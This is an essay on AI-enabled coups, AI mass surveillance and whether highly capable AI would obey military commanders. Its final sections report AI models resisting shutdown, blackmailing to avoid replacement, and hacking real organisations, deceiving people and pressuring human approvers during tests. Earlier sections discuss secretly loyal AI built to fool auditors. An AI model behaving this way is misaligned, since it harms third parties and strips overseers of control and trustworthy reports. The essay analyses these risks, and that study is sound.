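If an army buys AI from several companies, a plotter would have to compromise more than one of them. Suppose it has three suppliers and each has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a thousand. But if all three built their systems on the same company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect them all, and the chance might be close to 10 percent.

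Davidson agrees that even two independent companies would help a lot. One company's AI could operate a robot while the other's could shut it down, and each company could check the other's models. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the American military will have several suppliers for some time. But having several suppliers mostly protects the state from the companies. A president would not need to compromise any of them if he could order them all to make their machines obey him.

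Checking each system separately may also miss dangers that arise when they work together. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, analysed a simple model of a government's computing infrastructure run by five AI agents, each with limited permissions. No single agent could defeat a lawful order to stop a program, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents could. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one imaginary system, without an experiment, and do not claim to predict any political outcome. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that an army made up of individually safe AI systems would be safe as a whole. They also note that a faction or company could keep full control of AI systems after the lawful authorities had lost it, so the danger could exist even if the AI worked perfectly.

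### What the remaining soldiers could do

Armies will probably automate gradually, and many armed people will remain during that time. Filan suggested to Davidson that a plotter with a third of the army should lose to the other two-thirds. Davidson replied that this is true only if the two-thirds know they are on the same side. He thought a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of an army's AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

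The 90 percent matter more in that example. Human soldiers often do nothing because they are waiting to see what others do, but machines would do nothing only if their designers had made inaction the default, perhaps because it seemed safe. If the designers instead trained them to defend the lawful government, the plotter's forces could be outnumbered nine to one. The machines would then need some way to decide which government was lawful. Davidson argues that no setting is neutral, because an automated army will behave in some way during a crisis whether or not anyone thought about it beforehand.

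If robots still needed human mechanics, those mechanics could do much more to limit a ruler trying to hold a country for years than to stop a coup. Officers often decide within hours which side to support in a coup, and machines can run that long without repairs. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after discontent spread through society. A usurper with a small robot force could lose power the same way, unless AI could also replace the workers and officials who stopped cooperating.

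### Can a plotter trust the AI?

Filan argued that a company head who built a secretly loyal AI should worry that it was hiding other goals from him, since he would have proof that AI can hide its goals. Even if he were 95 percent sure of its loyalty, he would be taking a one in twenty chance of handing the world to a hostile AI when, like others who run AI companies, he already lives comfortably.

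Davidson was not convinced, because the company could train its AI to fool outside auditors while keeping its own, better tests secret, so the AI would have no practice at fooling those. He also expects people to be able to create secret loyalties before AI can hide its own goals unaided. A large research effort could teach a model how to pass each test, whereas a model with its own goals would have to work out how by itself.

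But he conceded part of the point. A company head planning a coup would want to get the AI into the military faster than otherwise, and a real fear of misalignment would discourage that. This is perhaps only slightly reassuring, because people who attempt coups often risk prison or death already, and those most likely to try may not be put off by a 5 percent chance of disaster. A plotter could also misjudge the AI and lose power to it after the coup.

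Davidson argued that a real automated army would have varied equipment and AI systems, perhaps hundreds of each, rather than identical robots running one company's model. A plotter's AI would have to build hidden control into enough of these systems while contractors and military security staff checked the designs, which he thought might be impossible. This is a serious practical problem for a company head, but a much smaller one for a president whose control is written into the specifications.

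### What Claude Mythos changed

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted who could use it. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an online essay published soon after the announcement, argues that the model makes some kinds of coup more plausible. With such a model, a small group could disrupt important systems faster and with less expertise, so it would need fewer members.

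Anthropic's response was Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access so they could repair their systems. The essay approves of this as a precedent, but points out that it also let one company decide who could defend themselves. The essay considers this a more immediate danger than an AI staging a coup by itself.

Mythos makes it more credible that plotters could gain the great advantage in hacking they would need to seize an army of machines, but by late 2026 no country had such an army. For now, hacking could do more to help an old-fashioned coup. Plotters could try to silence a government while officers were choosing sides, much as the Turkish plotters tried to do at CNN Türk, but they would still need soldiers.

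The story is also mixed evidence about exclusive access. For a time, one company chose who could use a model with unusual capabilities. But the export order in June showed that the government could also cut off access, a power that a president seeking an advantage over his opponents would want.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should see Mythos Preview less as a tool for misuse and more as a sign that people may lose control of AI. A model that escaped human control would be of little use to someone plotting a takeover.

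### How likely is it?

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, similar to his estimate for a takeover by AI, and called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would build superintelligence and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was more doubtful that anyone would do something as drastic as creating a secret loyalty, or that it would work. If each of those two things has a 40 percent chance, the chance of both is 16 percent, which he treated as close enough to 10. He also wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a president and a company head have separate routes to a coup. Using 25 percent for each step would give about 6 percent, and using 60 percent would give 36, so the estimate is mostly evidence that Davidson takes the danger seriously.

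Some routes need many more assumptions than others. A company head would have to gain a large lead in AI, hide his systems' loyalty to him from every auditor and spread those systems through a complicated military. A group building up forces in secret would need factories that run almost without people. A president would need only an army in which machines have replaced most of the soldiers who might refuse, and a rule that the machines put his orders first, so he would not need superintelligence, secrecy or a clever plan.

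How much to worry about presidents therefore depends mostly on how far armies replace people with machines, and on what the machines do when an order conflicts with the law. Armies are still far from replacing most of their people. How the machines respond to illegal orders depends on their design, and designers could get that wrong well before AI is capable enough for the other routes to a takeover.

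## Could AI let a government watch and coerce a whole population?

If surveillance lets the police arrest the organisers of a protest before it starts, the ruler never has to find out whether soldiers would fire on the crowd. Surveillance could therefore weaken soldiers' ability to limit a ruler long before robots replace any of them. Many governments already own the technology it relies on.

### From data to arrest

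A government that wants to coerce a population has to collect information about people, interpret it, choose whom to target and then act against them. Collection became easy years ago because phones record where people go, credit cards record what they buy and apps record whom they talk to. Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) contrasts this bulk surveillance with spying, which requires someone to work out what people are saying, so a government that tapped a phone still needed an officer to listen to the calls.

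Language models can now do much of the listening that surveillance requires. They can summarise a conversation and compare it with everything else the same person has written. They also make it easier to choose targets, since software can rank millions of people by how likely they seem to cause trouble. Someone still has to decide what counts as trouble and how many of the people on the list to target.

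Acting on the list is much harder to automate. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020), when someone whom Chinese police have blacklisted for petitioning the authorities books a ticket to Beijing, the system automatically alerts the local police, who then send officers to stop the traveller. Arrests also require cells and guards, and in most countries prosecutors and judges.

Officials may not act even when the software is right. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) mentions a government system that identified fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

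Some punishments require far fewer people to carry out than an arrest does. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and circulated their names within the bureaucracy using a simple computer program called Maisanta. Xu cites a study that found these voters' earnings fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points after the list came out. The government did this without AI and without having to imprison the people on the list.

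*AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) predicts that future systems will detect violations of almost any rule and fine the offender on the spot. It illustrates where this leads with the case of Lao Duan, a Chinese citizen who was blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. A government that controls payments, permits and benefits can make someone's life very difficult by changing a few database entries.

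### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose a government had AI read 13,000 tokens a day for each of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. A token is a chunk of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so this is nearly 10,000 words per person. People speak about 16,000 words a day, according to research cited in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), so the government could read a good part of what everyone says or writes.

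The total is 4.29 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a price typical of small models, that costs $429,000 a day, or about $157 million a year.

A leading model costs far more. *The Token Tax*, a sales paper from an AI company, values the 73.7 trillion tokens that Meta's employees used in 30 days at about $1.1 billion at Claude's current rates, or roughly $15 per million. At that rate, the annual bill would rise to $23.5 billion. The bill might be lower, because AI companies usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, and this job is mostly reading. A government could also have a small model read everything and pass the most suspicious 1 percent to a leading model, for about $390 million in total.

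East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, did this kind of work with people. Historians usually put its strength in 1989 at about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, in a country of about 16.4 million. To match that ratio, the United States would need about 1.8 million full-time staff, more than its entire active-duty military, and some 3.6 million informers. The table assumes that each full-time employee costs $100,000 a year and that informers work for nothing:

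| Method | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| A small model reads everything | $157 million |
| A small model reads everything and a leading model rereads 1 percent | About $390 million |
| A leading model reads everything | About $23.5 billion |
| Full-time staff at the Stasi's ratio | About $183 billion |

The computing power exists as well. *Photons = Tokens* reports that Google's models alone were processing about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025, and the whole programme would need about 13 percent of that.

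These figures leave out the cost of getting the data, which could be high if people encrypt their messages or leave their phones at home. They also leave out the officers who would act on the results. The comparison with the Stasi makes the software look better than it should, because the Stasi's staff and informers did more than listen. An informer could befriend a suspect, or find out what he said at dinner.

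However, a ruler has reasons besides money to prefer software. Xu argues that today's dictators seldom build anything like the Stasi because such an agency damages trust and economic growth, and because its huge bureaucracy of agents may threaten the dictator. A separate paper, *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020), reports a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less harm to people's trust in each other and to the regime's legitimacy. Students probably don't react exactly as a whole population would, though Xu found similar patterns in a national survey.

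### Does it reduce protest?

The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps the police prevent unrest. The researchers collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched about three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a municipal police department ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

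When unrest in a district was one standard deviation higher, the police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places that buy a lot of AI often have a lot of unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. When unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular district. The researchers could therefore test whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

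An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter, although this result is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis. The reduction was more than half where the police had bought both AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks. This makes it less likely that the results reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. But the police did not buy AI at random, so some other difference between districts could still explain the results.

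A 2026 conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reached a similar conclusion from different data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images, then compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras by themselves discouraged protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. Facial recognition probably has a wider effect because it lets the police find organisers before the next protest, whereas a camera works by frightening people who can see it.

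### More arrests and less welfare

Xu's main study shows that once a government can find its opponents, it may arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Dictators usually don't know who hates them, because people hide it. So they have to keep the whole population reasonably content, for instance with welfare and public services, to stop moderate critics from joining the radicals. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, it becomes cheaper to arrest them than to keep everyone content.

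Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that began as a set of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Counties in the early group then spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the estimation method. Their welfare spending grew more slowly than elsewhere. This welfare shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so a lack of money alone does not explain it.

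The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. Recorded political detentions there rose by about 0.1 per county per year, compared with a national average of only 0.13. Xu describes this as almost doubling the number of political prisoners. That is still only about 60 extra detentions a year across all the pilot areas, although the records are surely incomplete. If these are the right people to detain, a government may be able to prevent a great deal of protest by detaining very few people.

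Most of this happened before modern AI, so it is evidence about digital surveillance in general. It suggests that such surveillance doesn't always save labour. The counties in Xu's study spent more on police and courts, presumably because the system gave them more people to pursue. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits were desk officers. AI may therefore replace patrols while creating work for people who analyse its results.

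The Chinese government has not stopped people from protesting. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded dissent has continued to rise. In 2022, opposition to the country's COVID lockdowns grew for months despite heavy censorship, and ended in protests that openly criticised the national leadership. This is compatible with the other studies, because there might have been even more protests without the technology. But it shows that surveillance falls well short of total control, even in a country with more than 600 million cameras.

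### What security agencies are doing now

China uses both technology and an enormous number of people to watch its population. In Xinjiang, according to Carrozza and colleagues, the authorities monitor the Uyghur population with biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores. Across the country, neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations also keep watch. Chinese law does little to restrain the police. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets them use facial recognition in public places for the sake of "public security", a term they can interpret broadly.

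The United States has stronger laws, but agencies there are also using such tools on people at home. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the most prominent example, uses software from the data company Palantir to find immigrants. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for one of these tools, ELITE, and that new employees could see restricted information before passing background checks.

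In December, YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026) reported that ICE was paying contractors bonuses for locating immigrants, and that two in three street arrests were of people with no criminal record. The headline also refers to misidentifications by AI tools, but the arrest figure doesn't show that the software identified the wrong people, since someone can be in the country illegally without a criminal record. The bonuses show that the agency still needs people to find immigrants.

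ICE's records may also include people who are not immigrants. Chen (2026), in *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*, quotes a lawyer for the protesters who considers keeping such records a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Barrientos, in *ICE Put Protester Photos Into Palantir’s Surveillance Database*, describes allegations that agents recorded information about bystanders during operations in Maine. If the allegations are true, ICE has begun to use an immigration enforcement system to collect the kind of information a government would need to monitor its critics.

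*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six AI systems and warns about "symbolic safeguards", which Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes as accountability processes without meaningful enforcement. The missing assessment of ELITE seems a good example, because officials had a duty to explain the tool's risks to the public but started using it without doing so.

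### What American law allows

American police generally need a warrant to search someone's property or read their messages. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this protection to long-term location records held by phone companies. But agencies have taken the view that they may buy similar data from brokers without a warrant, because anyone could buy it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop most such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

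AI makes this gap more important. An agency with only a few analysts can make little use of a huge file of phone locations, but software could use it to work out who attends which church or political meeting. This was part of the background to Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. An OpenAI employee later wrote in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that OpenAI and the Pentagon both understood their own deal to rule out domestic mass surveillance with purchased data.

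Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act leaves another gap. It lets agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the same databases. Critics of the programme complain in Techdirt that the FBI can then search for and read an American's side of the conversation without a warrant.

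Congress let FISA Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection has continued under a one-year certification that a court approved in March. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Lawmakers were still arguing over whether to require a warrant before officials search the collected communications for Americans. In *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation urges Congress to close the gaps now, while no deadline is forcing it to renew the law unchanged.

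A change of government would not necessarily remove the danger, because the next government inherits the data. In *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin (2026) argues that the surveillance industry will tempt anti-democratic leaders for as long as it exists. This is a good argument for limiting what data agencies collect, as well as how they use it.

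### The narrow corridor

AI could also threaten liberty without increasing surveillance. Bullock and colleagues build on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" between a state so strong that it suppresses its citizens (a "despotic Leviathan") and one too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights (an "absent Leviathan"). A society stays in the corridor only while the power of the state and the power of its citizens remain in balance.

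Technology can strengthen or weaken a government's power over its people. Industrial workers were easy to organise and hard to suppress, and democratic governments responded with social insurance and collective bargaining. More recently, social media helped crowds mobilise against governments during the Arab Spring.

Advanced AI could strengthen the state by making society more "legible", a term from the political scientist James Scott. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, so they keep registers of births and demand financial reports. AI could let them monitor individuals in real time. It could also replace officials who use their own judgement. A program would probably cut off a family's benefits without delay, whereas a clerk who thought this cruel could hold up the paperwork, much as Colonel Balbas delayed firing his guns in Manila.

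But if advanced AI spreads widely, private groups might use thousands of AI agents to organise themselves better than the state can. People might stop relying on the government, or find that it could no longer protect them from criminals using the same tools. Bullock and colleagues therefore don't think keeping AI away from governments would be enough to preserve liberty.

They are probably right that both dangers are real, but a state could easily be too strong and too weak at the same time, though the image of a corridor suggests it must be one or the other. A government might read every message a journalist sends and still be unable to stop AI-assisted fraud. That failure could even lead frightened voters to demand more surveillance. We also can't tell from the theory how close a country is to either wall, so it is more useful for identifying dangers than for predicting what will happen.

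Much may depend on the institutions a country already has when it buys the technology. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a March 2026 study that found at least 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-enabled surveillance of cities. Nigeria alone had spent over $470 million. The article suggests that AI is more likely to reinforce existing problems, such as weak courts and politicised security services, than to suddenly turn democracies into dictatorships.

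Carrozza and colleagues agree that the greatest danger may be in countries that are partly democratic. China built its system over decades, whereas an aspiring autocrat can now buy much of the equipment ready-made. However, their own account of China gives a reason for doubt, because the system also relies on local officials and neighbourhood committees, which foreign companies can't supply. A government that buys the cameras without those people may identify many dissidents but still struggle to control them.

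### Errors, fear and adaptation

Even very accurate software would make an enormous number of mistakes if it monitored everyone. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the 330 million people in the earlier example, or 33,000 people, are planning serious resistance. Suppose also that the software catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 32,700 plotters and 3.3 million innocent people, so about 99 percent of the people flagged would be innocent.

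The government could not lock up everyone the model flagged, since American prisons and jails hold only about two million people. It could instead have officers spend ten hours checking each case, which would take about 18,500 full-time staff working for a year. The Stasi had far more staff than that, so the checking would be quite feasible for a large state. A better model could also reduce errors, particularly if it combined several kinds of data.

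Punishing innocent people by mistake could make repression less effective, even for a ruler who doesn't mind harming them. Xu cites research showing that targeted repression deters protest better than random repression. If the police arrest loyal citizens about as often as dissidents, people have less reason to stay loyal.

Fear can also distort the data. People who know that the government reads their messages may fill them with praise for it, and software trained on those messages could misclassify frightened citizens as contented. Tracking what people do can partly get around this, since movements are harder to fake than opinions. But rulers need to know about ordinary grievances as well as plots. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what local officials are hiding. If AI suppressed every complaint, the leadership might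 lose that information.

People also learn to avoid surveillance. In Xu's data, the gap in political detentions between pilot counties and the rest had closed by 2017. Xu could not tell whether the police had already arrested most of the dissidents they were looking for or the dissidents had learned to hide. Carrozza and colleagues note that people can organise by word of mouth and through groups they know in person. This works better for villagers angry about their land than for strangers trying to start a national movement. Carrozza and colleagues also suggest that censorship can backfire, because people can infer from a deleted post that something has happened.

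Citizens and courts can use AI too. It could help a small legal charity search thousands of arrest records for unlawful patterns, or help protesters coordinate without a leader the police could arrest. But the charity needs access to the records, which governments often keep secret. AI could also help it file a thousand lawsuits, but these would achieve little if the judges took orders from the ruler or the police ignored court rulings.

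## Would a highly capable AI obey military commanders?

Software that reads everyone's messages is useful to a ruler only if it reports what it finds, and robot police only if they go where they are sent. Human soldiers mostly obey for reasons their officers understand, such as pay, habit, fear of prison and loyalty to fellow soldiers. AI systems obey because of how their developers trained them, and nobody understands that training well enough to know whether it would still work on an AI that could plan better than the general staff.

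### The argument for override

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest case that it would not work, in the 2025 book that AI Frontiers summarised. They write about humanity as a whole, but the argument for an armed force needs four premises:

1. The AI has aims that differ from its commanders' aims.
2. Being stopped would frustrate those aims.
3. Armed forces are among the few bodies able to stop it.
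4. It is capable enough to act against them and win.

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. This could happen without the AIs being conscious or hating anyone.

If the four premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. The research leaders of MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. Reaching 90 percent from four independent premises would require being about 97 percent sure of each. They could fairly answer that the premises are not independent, since a superintelligence would be capable by definition.

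### Where different aims might come from

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that a superintelligence would very probably have goals, because solving problems over a long period is much the same as pursuing a goal. An AI that only answered questions might not have goals in any interesting sense, but one that ran an army's supplies for six months would have to keep fuel moving when bridges fell and trucks broke down. The same persistence might lead it to treat an officer's objection as another obstacle.

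Developers design how an AI learns rather than what it learns, so they cannot write the right aims directly into the software. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who use contraception. The comparison is only partly fair, because developers can, at least to some extent, read an AI's thoughts and correct it partway through, which was not possible in evolution. A critical review in Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment as a question that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle.

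Some evidence suggests that AI models can develop unwanted aims by accident. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which an experimental model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It then began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about ways to cheat, so the study shows that such a change can happen, but not how often it does.

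In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes a more mundane way for aims to diverge. People usually give an AI a goal and rules in ordinary language about what it must not do. Bengio argues that this works well as long as the AI can easily reach the goal under any reading of the rules. When it can't, it has a reason to look for a reading that permits what it needs to do, much as a company's tax lawyers might. War would produce many such cases, because an enemy who knows the rules of engagement will put missile launchers where the rules make them hardest to attack.

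### When resistance would pay

Almost any aim is harder for an AI to achieve once someone has switched it off. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's companion website, argues more broadly that a superintelligence would prefer plans in which others make few or no relevant decisions. An army whose officers can countermand orders is very far from that arrangement.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would tend to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether these theorems support fears of a catastrophe. Power would help with many goals, but this does not imply that an AI would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Hardly any people try to run their country, for example, even though running it would help most of them achieve more of what they want.

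One reason they don't try is that they would probably fail. Suppose an AI would achieve a share *h* of its aims by obeying its commanders, all of them by successfully overriding the commanders, and none if it tried and failed, because they would delete it. If the chance of success is *p*, overriding pays only when *p* is greater than *h*:

| Situation | Share achieved by obeying | Chance of success at which override pays |
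|---|---|---|
| The AI's aims nearly match its commanders' | 0.95 | Above 95% |
| The aims have little in common | 0.20 | Above 20% |
| Commanders are about to replace the AI with one that has other aims | 0.01 | Above 1% |

An AI with very different aims would still obey as long as a rebellion had less than a 20 percent chance of success, so its good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of what it would do later. An AI with almost the right aims is safe unless its chance of success is close to 100 percent, but a superintelligence's chance might be that high.

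The example assumes that the AI weighs everything against one stable set of aims, though it isn't clear that today's models do, and that it places no value on obedience itself. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, even when this would interfere with its other aims. The book expresses doubt that anyone knows how to train this reliably, and *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, one of its online supplements, discusses the difficulty.

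### Why an army would be in the way

An engineer can switch off a misbehaving chatbot. If copies of an AI were running in several countries, and people or machines were defending them, a government might have to seize or bomb the data centres, which only armed forces could do. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. The first AI would then have a reason to act against human institutions even if nobody was trying to switch it off.

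But armies also protect the power stations and chip factories that an AI needs. Robots still can't do most repairs, so an AI that got rid of its human helpers in 2026 would not have lasted long. Bengio expects this restraint to disappear once AI can do physical work through robots. He also argues that deals hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. This gives armed forces a reason to keep some strength that does not depend on AI.

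Lawfare's reviewer also asks whether the AI could win and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If weaker AIs tried to take control and failed, their commanders would have a warning, but the commanders might also conclude that such attempts are easy to defeat.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges the assumption that AI would keep making itself more capable. An AI that built a smarter successor would face much the same risk that people do, that the successor might not share its aims. If Salib is right, a misaligned AI might choose to stay at a level where an army could still defeat it. This is a good argument against that assumption, but it is much less reassuring while companies are competing to build smarter AI anyway.

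### Four reasons for not following orders

A robot that stands still when an officer orders it forward may have a broken sensor. It may also be refusing an illegal order, or pursuing some aim of its own. People tend to call all of these disobedience, although they need different remedies:

| Behaviour | What the AI is doing | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Pursuing the commander's aim but misjudging the facts | A battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, as American Patriots did in 2003 |
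| Reckless pursuit of a task | Pursuing the aim it received while ignoring limits or harm | A drone attacks a site outside its assigned area because it cannot find the target |
| Principled refusal | Declining an unlawful order | A robot will not fire on a peaceful crowd |
| Override for its own aims | Working against a valid order to get something nobody asked for | A planning system sabotages the model due to replace it |

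An AI that pursues a task recklessly can also break a valid order, and this can count as override even when the AI has no aims of its own. Such a system should stop once it finishes the task, but an AI with its own aims would have a reason to keep going, and perhaps to behave perfectly until it had a better chance to pursue them.

### The drone that killed nobody

The best-known story of a disobedient military AI describes events that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, but whose human operator sometimes told it not to attack. According to the society's report, Hamilton said that the drone killed the operator for getting in its way and, after trainers penalised this, destroyed the communications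 tower instead.

News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

The story is therefore evidence of what an Air Force officer worried about, not of how drones behave. The imaginary drone was also reckless rather than rebellious, since it pursued only the points that people had offered it. To learn this behaviour, it would have needed a simulation that let it attack its operator, and designers who forgot to penalise such attacks.

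### Shutdown and blackmail tests

In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether AI models would disobey instructions, though the tests did not involve weapons. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite being instructed to allow it. The model interfered far more often when the researchers left that instruction out.

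Critics suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. A researcher quoted in a reader's comment on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* tested this by changing the prompts. When the researcher told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, resistance fell to zero, even when the models had read that a better model would replace them. That is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation, at least in those models. Clear orders seem to help a great deal, but soldiers often have several orders in force at once, with no written ranking of which matters most.

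Blackmail is harder to explain as confusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails indicating that another AI would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs. An AI calculating how to achieve its aims, as in the earlier example, would have had little reason to resist such a successor.

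The Jerusalem Post reports rates of up to 96 percent for blackmail and similar misconduct in these tests, and similar behaviour by other companies' models. But the designers had left the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its fate, and most office inboxes do not contain a secret that could be used for blackmail. The percentages show what a model could do in such a situation, but not how often the situation would arise.

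Anthropic later blamed online text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, stories like the one about the drone may contribute to the behaviour. The company also said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models. In 2026, a follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog confirmed substantial progress on the original tests but described four other failures, including altering records and hiding a code change.

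Better scores on alignment tests are good news, but it is uncertain what they show. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company has made its model safer or merely taught it to do well on the tests. She calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says it has no settled methods of measurement.

### What Claude did in 2026

The 2026 evidence is more worrying because it involves real victims. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident in September, after searching 481 million records of its models' work.

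In the tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the environment connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The runs involved in the incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

In July Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were still in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. By September the company thought it had relied too heavily on this written reasoning. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

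Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the imaginary target had the same name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified the systems it was attacking as real, but it carried on in most reruns, so this may have been luck.

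Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It found no aims beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. If that is right, these were cases of reckless pursuit of an assigned task. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes an expert, Gan, who thought it should surprise nobody when an AI free to choose its own methods chooses unintended ones.

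Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, make the behaviour look somewhat worse. Here the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). Liu and Gold (2026) reported for CNN that it had used fake identities to deceive people. They also reported that models had pressured a human whose approval they needed, which AISI had not seen before. This is probably a serious concern for an army that relies on human approval as a safeguard.

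Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases in October. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data, sometimes on US government agencies' sites. The company judged these cases much less severe and said they had done minimal harm.

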